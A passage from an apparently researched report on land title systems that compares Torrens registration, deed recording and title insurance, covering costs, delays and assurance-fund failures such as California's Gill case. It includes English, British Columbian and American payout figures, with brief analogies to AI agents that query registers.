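*Title Systems and Land Values* (Miceli, Munneke and colleagues, 2002), an earlier, similar comparison of undeveloped land in the county, found that registration raised land value after controlling for owners' choice of system. Bare land is the better test of the theory, because title disputes are about the land and compensation for buildings does not complicate the price. The results for two of the three types of property therefore suggest a higher price under registration. Even a reliable premium would show only that owners gained, since in the researchers' own model part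 of the gain comes at the expense of people with old claims to the land.

### Who measured the costs, and who paid them

The fullest study of how American Torrens offices worked is *Torrens in the United States* (1978), by Blair Shick and Irving Plotkin of the research firm Arthur D. Little. According to McCormack, they did the study mainly for the American Land Title Association, the title insurers' trade body, and some legal scholars have questioned their objectivity for that reason. The association's magazine, *Title News* (1977), reports that members took a summary of the study to their representatives in Congress in September 1977, before the book appeared. The next day Shick and Plotkin presented their findings at the association's seminar for federal staff, just as the federal housing department was about to commission its own research on land records.

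Shick and Plotkin studied the fees that buyers and sellers pay to close a sale. In Cook County, registered transfers cost less than recorded ones for more expensive homes but more for cheaper homes, even without title insurance. Where the buyer insured a registered title, closing cost much more than an insured sale under recording. Plotkin told the seminar that title charges made up less than 10 per cent of a typical closing bill, so even a very good register could save a home buyer little. He and Shick also argued that taxpayers were subsidising developers, who used registration most, to clear titles that they could not otherwise sell.

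The figures for delay come from an even more interested party, John Jensen, a senior vice president of Chicago Title and Trust. He told the same seminar that buyers in Cook County waited six months on average for a Torrens certificate. He also said that the office could take two weeks after a sale to accept the documents, and that one developer could not collect his money or repay his construction loans until it had done so. A committee of the county's own recorder later reported a month's wait for a place at the office, which makes these delays plausible.

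In 1977 the economist Joseph Janczyk had reached the opposite result. He calculated that a registered transfer in Cook County cost about $100 less than a recorded one, in 1967 dollars, and urged the county to move recorded land into the register. But McCormack points out that Janczyk charged all of Chicago Title's local costs to the recording system, although the company also insured registered land. Janczyk also assumed that registered land needed no survey, and took many of his numbers from rough estimates by a few interviewees. Shick and Plotkin's figures have a different flaw. They measure what customers paid, and a lawyer or insurer may charge much more or less than the work costs.

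The housing department's contractor, the consulting firm Booz, Allen and Hamilton, measured what the public offices spent in three counties that ran both systems. According to its figures, which McCormack reprints, a transfer in Cook County cost $122.52 under Torrens and $19.19 under recording. The costs were $32.12 and $20.12 in Hennepin County, Minnesota, and $20.59 and $15.64 in Hamilton County, Ohio. Torrens cost more in all three counties, which supports Shick and Plotkin on the main point, but their 1977 estimate that a Torrens office costs four times as much to run fits none of them. The ratio was more than six in Cook County, 1.6 in Hennepin and 1.3 in Hamilton.

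Some of Cook County's extra spending paid for staff to compare signatures to catch forgeries, which Hennepin's staff did not do. Political patronage in Cook's government may also have raised the cost. All these figures cover only government costs, not the full cost to society, because they leave out the work that searchers and insurers did for buyers, the main expense that registration is meant to save.

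A small cost gap between the two systems did not guarantee that registration would survive. *Registered Land Abolishment*, from the Hamilton County Recorder's Office, reports that the county commissioners voted in August 2014 to end registration and that a lawsuit delayed the change until November 2015. Hennepin's office, by contrast, was covering its costs by the early 1990s, partly because it avoided issuing unnecessary certificates.

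### Hawaii's two branches

Hawaii has run its two title systems in one office. The Bureau of Conveyances has recorded deeds since 1859. Since 1903 owners have also been able to register their land through the Land Court, whose decrees the same bureau keeps up to date. In 1987 the state's House of Representatives asked whether there was a reason to keep both systems and whether merging them would save money. The legislature's research bureau answered in *Two Land Recording Systems* (Mardfin, 1987).

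Land Court judges had issued 1,846 decrees in 84 years, covering 13 per cent of the state's land, including more than half of Oahu and almost all of Lanai. As in Cook County, first registrations had almost stopped. Decrees peaked at 70 in 1927–28, and there was only one new application in the four years to mid-1987. Mardfin cites Shick and Plotkin's explanation that owners had already cleared most of the land with obvious title defects. The work of keeping the register current, however, was growing fast. The registration branch received 45,642 documents in 1975–76 and 99,945 in 1986–87, but gained only one post in ten years.

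| 1986–87 | Recording | Registration |
|---|---|---|
| Documents received | over 190,000 | 99,945 |
| Public operating cost | $480,511 | $585,263, including the Land Court |
| Fees collected | $1,211,324 | $1,367,051 |
| Wait for documents to come back, August 1987 | 6 months | 22 months |

On these figures, a registered document cost the state about $5.90 to handle and a recorded one about $2.50. Both branches covered their costs, whereas Shick and Plotkin had found a subsidy in every Torrens office they examined. But the registration branch's surplus was new. The legislature raised registration fees in 1986, and receipts roughly doubled in a year. The cost figures are also based on an even split of the bureau's budget between them, although fewer than half of its 44 posts belonged to the registration branch.

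The backlog delayed the certificates, because staff had not yet copied the new mortgages and sales onto them, but legal rights still dated from the minute the bureau received a document. For up to 22 months, a certificate could omit a mortgage that already bound the land. Even under registration, title companies therefore had to go beyond the certificate and trace the most recent part of every title through the pending documents, and they passed the cost on to owners and buyers. Like those title companies, an AI agent that queries any register needs to know the date through which the entry is current and needs access to the changes still waiting to be entered.

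Mardfin blamed a shortage of staff. Shick and Plotkin had estimated that a Torrens office needs two to three times as many people as a recording office for the same number of transactions, and she concluded that the branch needed at least 38 people, twice its 19 posts. But 38 seems closer to the top of the range than the minimum. By her own figures, at most 25 people handled about twice as many documents on the recording side, so the same estimate gives between 25 and 38 people for the branch.

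The state's guarantee had cost little but had almost no money behind it. In 84 years Hawaii had paid one claim, for $110,000 in 1986. Mardfin estimated that registration fees had raised about $115,600. She warned that an empty fund could cause the system to collapse, which she believed had happened in California.

The attorney general's office, which wrote one chapter of the report, described weaknesses in the recording system. State lawyers had encountered several deeds to the same plot, some from people with no link to its chain of title. In one dispute, a family claimed land at the Makapuu lighthouse based on a deed that the lawyers called "self-serving". The office saw no legal obstacle to keeping both systems, and thought that abolishing the Land Court would probably not require the state to compensate owners.

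Mardfin gave the legislature three options. Compulsory registration would clear every title, but many owners could not afford the court process, which took two years in one case she followed. Ending registration would be workable, since states that had done it recalled no problems. She recommended the third option, keeping both systems and paying for more staff, because users complained about the backlog, not the principle of registration. Most of the lawyers, judges and title company managers she interviewed agreed. Some preferred to buy registered land, though they had no figures showing that it sold for more.

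Hawaii kept both systems after her study. The legislature had already voted $255,000 to computerise the registration branch, and officials hoped to cut the wait to ten days. In 1992 McCormack still counted Hawaii among the five states that made substantial use of Torrens, and put its share of registered parcels at nearly 45 per cent, probably the highest in the country.

### How each system changes the other

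Arruñada and Garoupa object to drawing conclusions from places like these, because systems that run side by side distort each other. The evidence from both places supports their objection. The register attracts doubtful titles, which makes the recording system look safer than it would alone. Shick and Plotkin found that Americans used Torrens overwhelmingly to clear up bad titles.

The cost per transfer also depends on volume. In the year that Booz, Allen and Hamilton examined, Cook County's Torrens office handled 16,324 transfers and its recording office 81,112. The $122.52 per transfer therefore overstates what a county would have paid if it had only registration and several times the volume.

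Title insurance distorted the comparison most. Mortgage investors bought loans nationwide and demanded insurance everywhere because most of the country used recording. A registered owner in Chicago therefore paid for both the register and a policy that the register should have made unnecessary. Some buyers had their own reason to insure, because Torrens titles had exceptions such as unpaid taxes and builders' claims that had not yet reached the register, but investors would have asked for a policy anyway. A directory of suppliers' bank accounts could have the same problem. If a firm's auditors still required a full trace of every changed account, the directory would only add to the firm's costs, however accurate it was.

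Some failures had causes other than distortion. Nogueroles Peiró, in *The failure of the Torrens System in the United States of America*, counts Torrens laws in nineteen states at the start of the twentieth century and in only four today. He attributes the decline to mistakes in the laws' design, especially New York's, and to vested interests. McCormack puts more weight on the county officials who had to run a system that cost them more than recording and earned them less. In Cook County, one elected official ran both offices and could close the more expensive one while every owner still had a place to file a deed.

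## How California's title guarantee failed

Registration declined in Cook County and Hawaii because few new owners joined and the offices worked slowly. California's register had the same problems, and in 1937 a single judgment also emptied the assurance fund that backed its guarantee. Fifteen years later, the state still had not refilled the fund.

The main evidence is the California State Lands Commission's *Report on Land Title Law of California* (1953). The legislature ordered the inquiry in 1949 and funded it with $10,000. The Commission's staff collected figures from the counties, and the law school of the University of Southern California analysed the state's statutes and court decisions. James Short, a Chicago lawyer, covered Cook County. Nathaniel Bidwell, a former assistant attorney general of Massachusetts, covered that state and supervised the fieldwork.

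Unlike Shick and Plotkin's study, this one was not done for a title insurers' association. But its recommendations came from the California State Lands Commission (1952) and its staff, not from the outside experts. The draft the Commission discussed in December listed nine defects in registration and asked the legislature to hold more hearings. The version it adopted a month later recommended abolishing registration and added a tenth defect, that registration cost owners at least as much as recording with title insurance. The study's findings about the fund therefore deserve more weight than its final recommendation.

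### What the certificate promised

California passed its first Torrens law in 1897, but nobody received a certificate until 1908. The State Lands Commission attributed this partly to a 1906 law, passed after the San Francisco fire had destroyed the public records, that let owners prove their title once in court without joining a register. San Francisco eventually issued only 34 Torrens certificates, although a similar loss of records in Chicago had helped create the register there.

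In November 1914 voters adopted a new law with 61.5 per cent in favour, according to the ballot record *Land Title Law* (1914). Because voters had enacted it, only voters could amend it. To register land for the first time, the owner had to file a petition in court, notify everyone with a known interest and obtain a decree. The owner then paid 0.1 per cent of the land's assessed value (the value used for property tax) into a statewide assurance fund, to which later buyers paid nothing.

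*Wild's Annotation of the Torrens Land Title Law of California* (Wild, 1915), by a Pasadena lawyer, set out what owners got in return. The certificate had the state's authority behind it, and the decree settled the title against everyone, known or unknown, though a person with an older claim had one year to sue. Even within that year, a good-faith buyer of the registered land would keep it, and the successful claimant would have to seek payment from the fund. The case that emptied the fund tested this promise.

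### One false affidavit

On 2 October 1917 a landowner named Austin petitioned to register a plot in Imperial County. A Nevada company held a $55,000 trust deed on it, which worked as a mortgage under California law. Austin's petition disclosed the debt but alleged that the company had obtained the trust deed by fraud, and asked the court to cancel it. The only evidence that the company knew of the case was a false affidavit in which a private individual swore to having served it the papers.

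The company did not know about the case, so it did not answer. The court entered a default against it on 5 December and two days later cancelled the trust deed and ordered registration. On 13 December Austin received a certificate that did not mention the debt. He at once transferred the land to a man named Thomason, who by the next day had his own certificate, which also omitted the debt.

Thomas Gill and his wife bought the land from Thomason on 8 February 1918 for $31,400 and received their certificate five days later. Two days after that, the holder of the trust deed sued in federal court. The Gills stayed on the land and defended their title for nine years. They lost, and in 1927 the land was sold to pay the debt.

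On Wild's reading of the Act, they should have kept it. But in *Gill v. Frances Inv. Co* (1927), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit refused to treat Gill as an innocent buyer. He had dealt in farmland and mortgages for years, and the judges thought several facts should have made him investigate beyond the certificate. The holder of a $55,000 note had lost without a trial, and nobody had handed the note back. The proof of service rested on one person's word. Thomason could not produce the shares in the local water company, without which the land was practically worthless, and Austin was still living on the land.

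The Gills then claimed on the fund, which paid people who had lost land without being negligent. The state treasurer, who held the money, argued that the same warning signs proved Gill negligent. The California Court of Appeal rejected this argument in *Gill v. Johnson* (1937). The Act invited buyers to rely on the certificate, so relying on it could hardly count as negligence. If Gill had read the court file, he would have found everything in order, including proof of personal service and an order cancelling the trust deed. Gill won compensation because the law had told him he did not need to trace the land's history, even though he had lost the land for failing to do so.

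The state court's point about the file applies to any trace that relies only on documents. An agent reading this file would have found an unbroken series of records leading to a false statement. Asking the company whether it had received the papers would have exposed the fraud, just as calling the supplier's old number would expose a false invoice.

The treasurer also argued that the fund owed no more than $31,400, the price Gill had paid and the sum a court had already awarded him against Austin. The California Court of Appeal compared the fund to an insurer. Under the Act, the fund owed the land's market value when the owner lost it, which was $48,000.

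Torrens funds usually compensate the old owner, but here the fund paid the buyer. *Torrens Titles and Title Insurance* (Cushman, 1937) showed from cases in several states that American courts generally refused to let a registration decree bind a person in possession whom the applicant knew about but had not served with notice. California's courts had held in 1922 that the constitution did not allow it. The American funds therefore had to cover buyers whose certificates failed as well as owners who lost their land through registration.

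### Why the fund could not pay

Cushman reported that California's fund held $39,829.99 at the end of 1936. The judgment was for $48,000 plus interest at 7 per cent. Contributions to the fund were 0.1 per cent of assessed value, so the judgment, before interest, equalled the contributions on $48 million of land, while the fund's balance represented less than $40 million. In June 1952, with accrued interest, the fund had a deficit of $7,921.21.

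A levy on the price Gill paid would have raised $31.40. If every registered plot had been the same size and price as his, it would have taken levies on about 1,530 of them to cover the loss of one. A third of that number comes from the rise in the land's value between 1918 and 1927, because the fund collected on the old value and paid on the new one. If assessors valued land at half its market price, the number would double.

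Such a fund can also fail when its fees cover the expected claims, because individual claims can be large. Suppose, as an invented example, that each registered plot has one chance in 2,000 of a total loss. A levy of 0.1 per cent of each plot's value then raises twice the expected claims. With 1,000 equal plots, the fund can pay for one loss, and the chance of two or more is about 9 per cent. With 10,000 plots, it can pay for ten, and the chance of more than ten is about 1.4 per cent. A small register therefore needs either a much higher fee or a backer with more money. A new directory of supplier accounts would have the same problem, since one large misdirected payment could exceed everything it had collected.

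The funds that Cushman compared varied enormously in size:

| Fund | Balance | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Cook County, March 1937 | $444,963 | $17,196 paid |
| Massachusetts, end of 1936 | about $250,000 | $2,300 paid |
| California, end of 1936 | $39,830 | $48,000 judgment |
| New York City, March 1937 | $1,605 | none |
| York County, Nebraska | $182 | $19,890 judgment |

The Gill judgment would have taken about a fifth of the Massachusetts fund and a ninth of Cook County's. In Massachusetts and North Carolina, the state treasury also had to make up any shortfall. Nebraska's law seemed to put the county's credit behind its fund, but a federal court held that the constitution allowed the claimant only the $182 in the fund. California's constitution barred gifts of public money for private use, so its certificate holders had little hope that the treasury would cover their losses.

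The guarantee would have been slow even with money in the fund. Gill bought the land in 1918 and was still in court nineteen years later, after one federal case and several state appeals. Cushman, who was arguing for title insurance, says insurers, by contrast, usually pay a just claim without a lawsuit.

### What the inquiry found

Between 1937 and 1949 only four owners in California registered land for the first time, the last of them in 1945. The State Lands Commission blamed the Gill case for the collapse. The case probably wasn't the only cause, because Cook County's register also almost stopped growing after 1937, even though its fund was the richest of the five.

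The system was still large. Counties had issued over 270,000 certificates, about four-fifths of them in Los Angeles County, while 37 of the state's 58 counties had never used the law. The Commission estimated that about 79,000 parcels remained in the system, up from its estimate of 70,000 in a draft a month earlier. The public lost well over $100,000 a year running the system, more than twelve times the fund's shortfall.

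Its first criticism was that the fund insured the original certificate as well as later mistakes. First registration carries the most risk because it depends on old evidence and on finding everyone who might object, and the applicant gains if those people stay silent. In the Gill case, every later entry followed correctly from the first.

The second was that the fund could not grow with the value of the land it covered. Owners paid once, based on the assessed value at first registration, but as long as the land stayed registered, the fund was liable for its current value.

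Low fees also meant that counties tended to hire too few staff, and unskilled ones. A court decree backed the first certificate, but every later one depended on the registrar's reading of the documents that buyers and sellers filed. Registration also needed more paperwork for each sale than recording did, so there were more chances for mistakes.

Buyers had noticed the weaknesses and searched behind the certificate, although the Act told them they need not. The Commission supported them with a passage from Richard Powell, a law professor who had studied registration in New York. Powell thought a certificate unsafe if the court had left out someone with a recorded interest, if an inspection of the land would have revealed other rights, or if the registration proceedings were irregular. Powell was not neutral, and McDougal, in *Title Registration and Land Law Reform*, describes his book as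 a condemnation of the system that had drawn "uncompromising criticisms". But the Gills' loss supports him on this point. Even a sound certificate only summarised the mortgages on a plot, so a careful buyer often needed the documents and a lawyer to read them.

The last main defect was in the records outside the register. Officials built each first entry from an abstract of the recorded deeds, but California's deed indexes listed people's names without describing the land. Other claims were in the files of the county clerk, the tax collector and the probate and bankruptcy courts. Both Bidwell and the law school concluded that no register could work well without a good recording system beneath it. This applies to any register that takes its first entries from older files, but it does not explain the case that broke California's register. Austin's petition named the trust deed, so the court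 knew of the debt, but it accepted false proof that the company holding the trust deed had been notified.

### Repairs that the state rejected

The State Lands Commission sketched a replacement law for the legislature to consider:

- The fund would cover only errors made after the first certificate.
- No claim could exceed the assessed value of the lost interest at the time of the loss.
- Every new certificate would bring a fresh payment into the fund, based on the current assessed value.
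- Fees would come closer to the cost of the work.
- Courts would appoint the examiners of title, and fee income would pay them.
- A state inspector would advise the county registrars.
- Each county's voters would choose between the new register and recording.

The repeated payment would have let the fund grow with land prices, and the cap would have stopped one large claim from emptying it. The first change is harder to defend, because it would have kept the fund solvent in 1937 by leaving the Gills with neither land nor compensation. Massachusetts already had this rule, as Cushman notes, and also made claimants exhaust every other remedy first. Its payments of only $2,300 over almost forty years therefore reflect narrow cover as well as careful work. An agent's operator comparing guaranteed registers should check whether the guarantee covers the first entry, because a keeper with an excellent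 claims record may have excluded the most likely source of loss.

Bidwell recommended a specialist land court like the one in Massachusetts. The Commission replied that the results would not justify reorganising the state's judiciary. It doubted that even a repaired register could be as economical as recording, and advised against adding state money to the fund, which would remain vulnerable. It also argued that abolition would take nothing of value from certificate holders, partly because the fund backing their certificates was empty. This argument is weak because the state itself had left the fund empty, and clearing the deficit would have cost about as much as one month's running losses.

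By then owners could already withdraw their land from the register, because voters had approved voluntary withdrawal in 1950 with 72.9 per cent in favour (*Land Titles. Torrens Act*, 1950). About 2,000 parcels a year were returning to the recording system. The Commission expected this to empty the register in fifteen to twenty years, but at that rate 79,000 parcels would take about forty. In 1954, 72.4 per cent of voters gave the legislature power to amend or repeal the Act (*Land Titles. Torrens Act*, 1954). California is not among the five states where McCormack still found substantial use of Torrens in 1992.

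### Why most American registers faded and a few lasted

Other states lost their registers even though their funds had not gone bankrupt, partly because first registration was expensive. Courts struck down the first Illinois law because it let an official decide who owned land, and the first Ohio law partly because it did not require personal notice to known rival claimants. American owners therefore had to bring a court case to register their land, which Cushman found cost more than title insurance. The case also invited neighbours to dispute boundaries that nobody had questioned. An insurer could cover a title with a small flaw by taking a bond from the seller, whereas a court would register only a good title.

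Lenders' distrust was another reason, and in California it came before the 1937 judgment. Cushman cites a 1935 survey in which a Los Angeles bank had made 1,800 loans, fewer than 1 per cent of them on registered land. The Pacific Mutual Life Insurance Company had made four loans on registered land. Both lenders also had title insurance on those loans. Some life insurers did accept a certificate alone in Massachusetts, Minnesota and Chicago, so lenders seem to have judged each register separately.

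Supporters of Torrens usually blame title companies for its failure. In a 1914 letter printed by Wild, Cook County's registrar complained that the companies paid estate agents, lawyers and bankers 10 per cent commission, creating "an army of commission salesmen" against the register. McCormack doubts that such opposition mattered much. He mainly blames inertia, and notes that as of 1992 no registration system had replaced an entrenched recording system in any major independent country. Most places that used Torrens had been British colonies with no established land records when they adopted it. The officials who ran the registers also had little attachment to them. In California, the president and the secretary-treasurer of the County Recorders' Association signed the ballot argument for letting owners withdraw from the register.

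By 1950 California's register had all the design faults that Nogueroles Peiró lists: expensive first registration, poor examination of titles, a badly regulated fund, and the right to withdraw from the register, which Torrens had advised against.

Massachusetts avoided most of these problems. It set up a separate court with three judges trained in title work, a chief examiner and its own engineers. The court's chief judge admitted that this was hardly Torrens's system, since Torrens had wanted to keep judges out. Owners paid the 0.1 per cent levy again whenever registered land passed by inheritance. The fund must also have received other money, because it held $225,442 in January 1914, but the levy on the $46.3 million of land in the petitions filed by then would have raised about $46,000. Even so, only about a tenth of the state's titles were on the register in the 1930s.

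Minnesota also charged its levy again when land was inherited. Its law required an examiner to find out who occupied the land, and many examiners visited it to do so.

The registers that survived in Hawaii and Minnesota's Hennepin County charged enough to cover the daily work, while those in Cook County and California did not. Survival did not depend on a solvent fund. Cook County closed its register despite having the richest fund of the 1930s, and Hawaii kept its register open after spending nearly all of its fund on one claim in 1986.

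## What each system costs and pays out

Massachusetts paid only $2,300 from its assurance fund in almost forty years, partly because the fund covered so little. Low payouts are also hard to interpret today, when the sums are larger. American title insurers and the land registry for England and Wales both spend a small part of their income on claims. This share, the payout ratio, can be small because the insurer or registry catches errors early, but also because it refuses claims, charges too much, or has not yet heard about its mistakes.

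### Where an American premium goes

The American Land Title Association (ALTA, 2026) reports that title insurers took $18.5 billion in premiums in 2025 and paid a little over $667 million in claims, about 3.6 per cent. The NAIC, an association of state insurance regulators, reports in *U.S. Property & Casualty and Title Insurance Industries* (2026) that insurers of cars, homes and businesses spent 66.5 per cent of their premiums on losses and the cost of handling them. It puts the matching figure for title insurance at 4.4 per cent, which is higher than ALTA's because it includes losses that insurers expect to pay as well as those they have paid.

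Title insurers had an operating income of $20.0 billion in 2025, nearly all of it from premiums. That money went roughly as follows, based on the NAIC's totals and percentages.

| Use of the income | Billions of dollars | Out of every $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to or kept by title agents | 13.2 | $66 |
| Insurers' own staff | 2.9 | $15 |
| Other operating expenses | 2.1 | $10 |
| Claims and the cost of handling them | 0.8 | $4 |
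| Operating gain | 1.0 | $5 |

Title agents are mostly local firms that search the records, examine the title and issue the policy on the insurer's behalf. Their $66 pays for this work and for bringing in the customer, and the NAIC does not separate the two. Halid and Hassim point out that buyers or sellers can pay for searches, abstracts, document preparation and closing services on top of the premium.

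Much title searching repeats earlier searches. A lender's policy ends when the borrower repays the loan, so a homeowner who refinances has to buy a new one. The credit rating agency Fitch, which the NAIC cites, attributes most of the growth in 2025 premiums to commercial property and to homeowners replacing the expensive mortgages they had taken out in 2023 and 2024. Insurers had examined these homeowners' titles only a year or two before. Cairns's landowner likewise proved his title when he bought and had to prove it again when he borrowed.

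Halid and Hassim explain that most large insurers also build a title plant, a private database compiled from the public files. The five largest underwriters hold about 76 per cent of the market, according to ALTA, so several companies may maintain copies of the same county's deeds.

### What the English register collects and pays

HM Land Registry keeps the register of more than 27 million titles in England and Wales. Its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) gives revenue of £500.6 million and running costs of £476.1 million. The registry also invested £62.4 million in software, equipment and buildings. Leaving out depreciation, its running costs and investment came to about £512 million, slightly more than its customers paid.

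The registry paid £2,441,709 in indemnities on 775 claims, or 0.49 per cent of its revenue. That total covers every kind of mistake, including the registry's own clerical errors.

| Cause of the loss | Claims paid | Amount, including costs | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and forgery | 5 | £933,000 | 38% |
| Wrong or missing register entries | 80 | £910,000 | 37% |
| Wrong extent of a plot | 77 | £361,000 | 15% |
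| Errors in filed extracts, lost documents and administrative errors | 593 | £204,000 | 8% |
| All other causes | 20 | £33,000 | 1% |

One forged transfer cost £580,183, almost a quarter of the total. The registry had paid £1,623,932 on 745 claims in 2024–25, so one or two frauds can change the annual total by half.

The accounts also give a market price for something close to what an AI agent would buy, a guaranteed answer to a query. The registry earned £154.9 million from 22.7 million requests for official copies and official searches, about £6.80 each, and answered more than 90 per cent of them automatically and at once. Claims for mistakes in the searches and copies themselves came to about £33,000, or roughly a seventh of a penny per request. Most compensation was for wrong entries in the register, which an accurate search would have reproduced. The main risk in a guaranteed lookup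 is therefore that a fact was entered wrongly, and the fee pays largely for the earlier work of registering it.

### The frauds that someone noticed

HM Land Registry published separate fraud figures for 2024–25 to reassure homeowners. It received 4,429,092 applications to create or update entries and identified 86 as fraudulent, about one in 51,500. It stopped fraudulent applications against property worth more than £59 million, and made four payments for fraud, totalling £398,964.

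The four successful frauds may not all have come from that year's 4.4 million applications, and others may have gone undetected. The registry says that payments may relate to applications from earlier years, because a fraud takes time to detect, investigate and put right. The 86 attempts are only those that somebody noticed. If a forger registered a transfer that year and the owner has not yet found out, the application still counts as genuine.

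New fraud claims are also much larger than those the registry pays. In 2025–26 it received nine, valued at £6.0 million, while the five it paid cost £0.9 million. Some of the nine will fail or settle for less, but if all succeeded in full, they would cost more than twice the registry's entire indemnity bill for the year.

### The cost of waiting

Fees do not include the cost of delay. For each of five main application types, the registry tracks how long applications have been waiting, excluding the oldest 5 per cent. Today's Conveyancer's *‘Meaningful progress’ in outstanding applications, HMLR annual report reveals* reports that the wait peaked at 19.9 months in 2022–23. By March 2026 it had fallen to 8.9 months.

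Today's Conveyancer, a trade news site, puts the registry's backlog at 433,000 applications, while the registry's own report gives 587,000. Both report an 8 per cent fall, but only the registry's figure is consistent with such a fall from the previous year's total of 636,000, reported in Legal Futures' *Land Registry misses targets on tackling errors and productivity*. At the registry's usual intake of about 18,000 applications a day, 587,000 is a little over six weeks' work.

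The registry finished half of its changes to existing titles within eight days. An applicant's legal rights are protected from the day the application arrives, as they were in Hawaii. When a delay threatens a sale or causes other hardship, the applicant can ask for a fast track. The registry received around 424,000 such requests, equal to about 9 per cent of the year's applications. It dealt with 95.6 per cent of them within ten working days, which sometimes meant only asking for missing information.

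Applicants' own mistakes add to the delay. In a typical year, the registry sends out about 800,000 letters about avoidable errors and omissions, which it estimates cost the property industry £17 million, seven times what it pays in indemnities. A registry can pay less in indemnities by checking harder, but the checks also take up its customers' time and add to their correspondence.

### A small fund with an insurer behind it

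British Columbia runs a smaller guarantee through the Land Title and Survey Authority, a not-for-profit corporation. Its *Management’s Discussion and Analysis Of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* (2026) reports revenue of C$63.2 million for the year to March 2026, almost exactly what it spent on operations. Software examined two-thirds of the applications. The assurance fund has stood at C$6.0 million since 2013, less than a tenth of one year's revenue.

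LTSA defends this sum by citing an independent actuary's 2022 review, the small number of claims, and insurance that would pay if a large claim exhausted the fund. California had no such insurance in 1937. LTSA's total provisions, including those for any claims it expected to pay from the fund, were only C$861,000.

Halid and Hassim explain that the fund compensates people who wrongly lose an interest in land, but not an innocent buyer who acquires an interest from a fraudster. The small number of claims in British Columbia therefore reflects this restriction as well as the quality of the register.

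### Comparing the cost of a transfer

No published accounts give the full cost of one transfer under either system. The closest comparison is income and claims per policy issued for title insurers, and per application received for land registries.

| | United States, 2025 | England and Wales, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One title policy | One application to change the register |
| Number of units | 13.6 million | 4.6 million |
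| Income per unit | $1,367 | £108 |
| Claims paid per unit | $51 | £0.53 |
| Claims as a share of income | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| Costs left out | County recording offices, closing charges, some searches | Buyers' lawyers, private title insurance, delay |

At an assumed rate of $1.33 to the pound, £108 is about $144, roughly a tenth of the American figure. The English figure includes income from searches and copies, which buyers also need. Fees for changing the register alone come to £60.

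American policies and English applications are not exactly equivalent units. An American buyer with a mortgage often needs two policies, one for the owner and one for the lender. Many English applications have nothing to do with a sale, such as when joint owners divide their shares. Commercial property also raises the American average; residential policies alone averaged $1,063.

The costs that the table leaves out matter more. An English buyer normally pays a conveyancer (a lawyer or other specialist in property transfers) to read the register, deal with the contract and prepare the application. The American premium exceeds the English registry's income by about £920 per unit, and a conveyancer's bill could close much of that gap. The accounts therefore show that running and guaranteeing a national register costs much less than running the title insurance industry, but not that the whole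 transfer is cheaper.

The English figure also looks better because of money spent long ago. The register already covers more than 90 per cent of the land, and only 67,490 of the 4.6 million applications were first registrations. Fees averaged about £295 for each of these, against about £43 for a change to an existing title. A country that adopted registration today would face the higher price for nearly every plot.

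The claims row is the most surprising, with American insurers paying about 70 times as much per policy as the English registry paid per application. The 3.6 per cent is therefore large compared with the cost of errors in a mature register, though it looks tiny beside other insurance. Some of the difference arises because American policies cover legal defence and a wider range of defects, such as a lack of access to the land. But an American owner's policy usually excludes defects that arise after it begins, whereas the English guarantee also protects an owner against a forgery committed years later.

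### How to read a low payout

Suppose two directories of bank accounts each charge a firm 1 per lookup, and the firm uses them to pay invoices of 8,000. The first is wrong once in 100,000 lookups and refunds the whole loss, paying out an average of 0.08 per lookup. The second is wrong once in 1,000 lookups, but its terms exclude 99 per cent of losses, so it also pays out 0.08. Both have a payout ratio of 8 per cent, but the firm bears no loss with the first and loses an average of 7.92 per lookup with the second, nearly eight times the fee.

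An agent's operator needs to know the error rate and the share of losses that the keeper refuses to compensate. The operator can't work out either from the payout ratio. A low ratio has four possible explanations, and each needs separate evidence.

Title insurers say that most of their spending stops claims from arising. ALTA's chief executive, Chris Morton, describes the work behind each policy as "extensive research, risk mitigation and consumer protection". The argument has a sound basis because a title policy, unlike car insurance, mostly covers defects that already exist when it starts, so a careful search can find them. If a title agent finds an unpaid mortgage and has the seller clear it before the sale, the insurer's spending has protected the buyer without producing a claim.

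How far prevention justifies the price depends on what the searches cost and how many defects they catch, and the industry's totals show neither. The agents' $66 includes selling costs, and where customers pay separately for the search, the premium doesn't cover it. A search for a refinancing covers only a year or two of new records, and McKenzie's searcher in Chicago read back just 24 months even for a purchase. The argument about prevention is better supported for the English registry, because it spends about three-quarters of its running costs on staff and leaves far fewer losses to compensate.

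In 2025–26 the English registry paid claimants about a third of the recorded value of the claims it settled. It paid £2.4 million on 775 claims with a maximum recorded value of £5.8 million, and nothing on another 278 valued at £1.6 million. Some claimants had probably asked for too much, so the unpaid two-thirds is an upper limit on what the registry's rules and its defence of claims kept from people with real losses.

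Other funds make claiming even harder. Halid and Hassim report that New South Wales required claimants to sue whoever had caused the loss before applying to the fund, and strongly contested the claims that reached it. Victoria and Western Australia let claimants apply to the fund directly. In Singapore, the registrar can pay no more than $1,000 without a minister's approval or a court ruling. New South Wales has raised money for its fund with a levy of A$4 on each registered dealing. At that rate, it takes 250,000 dealings to pay for one loss of A$1 million, which gives officials a reason to resist large claims.

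However, a refusal does not always mean that the cover is narrow. The NSW *Department of Customer Service Annual Report 2024–25* describes a claim by a developer who had bought land as part of a combined shopping and housing project. The register had omitted an easement, a neighbour's right over the land, that allowed only parking on the ground floor. The Registrar General later restored it. The courts accepted that the mistake had caused a loss, but awarded only the developer's legal costs. The land had lost no value, because local planning rules suspended the easement once the council approved the building.

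**Late or undiscovered losses.** Claims paid this year mostly come from policies and entries of earlier years, so the ratio of claims to premiums falls when business booms. In the United States, premiums rose by 13.8 per cent in 2025 while claims dipped from $676 million to $667 million, so the ratio fell from about 4.2 to 3.6 per cent. WRENews' *Q1 Title Insurance Premiums Totaled $4.5 Billion* (2026) reports claims of nearly $151 million for the first quarter of 2026, about 3.4 per cent of premiums. But timing doesn't explain why the American ratio is so low. Even compared with premiums from 2021, when insurers sold far more policies and took in roughly $26 billion, the claims of 2025 come to only about 2.5 per cent.

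Government actuaries estimate the losses still to come in England and Wales. The registry has set aside £43.3 million, nearly eighteen times what it paid out in 2025–26. Of this, £33.7 million is for errors and frauds already in the register that nobody has reported. The total has barely changed in two years, which suggests that unreported losses are not accumulating faster than the registry pays them.

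In the actuaries' extreme adverse case, the total would be £62.9 million. If the registry had to find the whole difference in one year, its payouts would still be only about 4.4 per cent of revenue. The estimate is based on past claims, so it would not include a new kind of fraud that owners had not yet discovered. The registry also admits that it does not know how many unreported errors the register contains.

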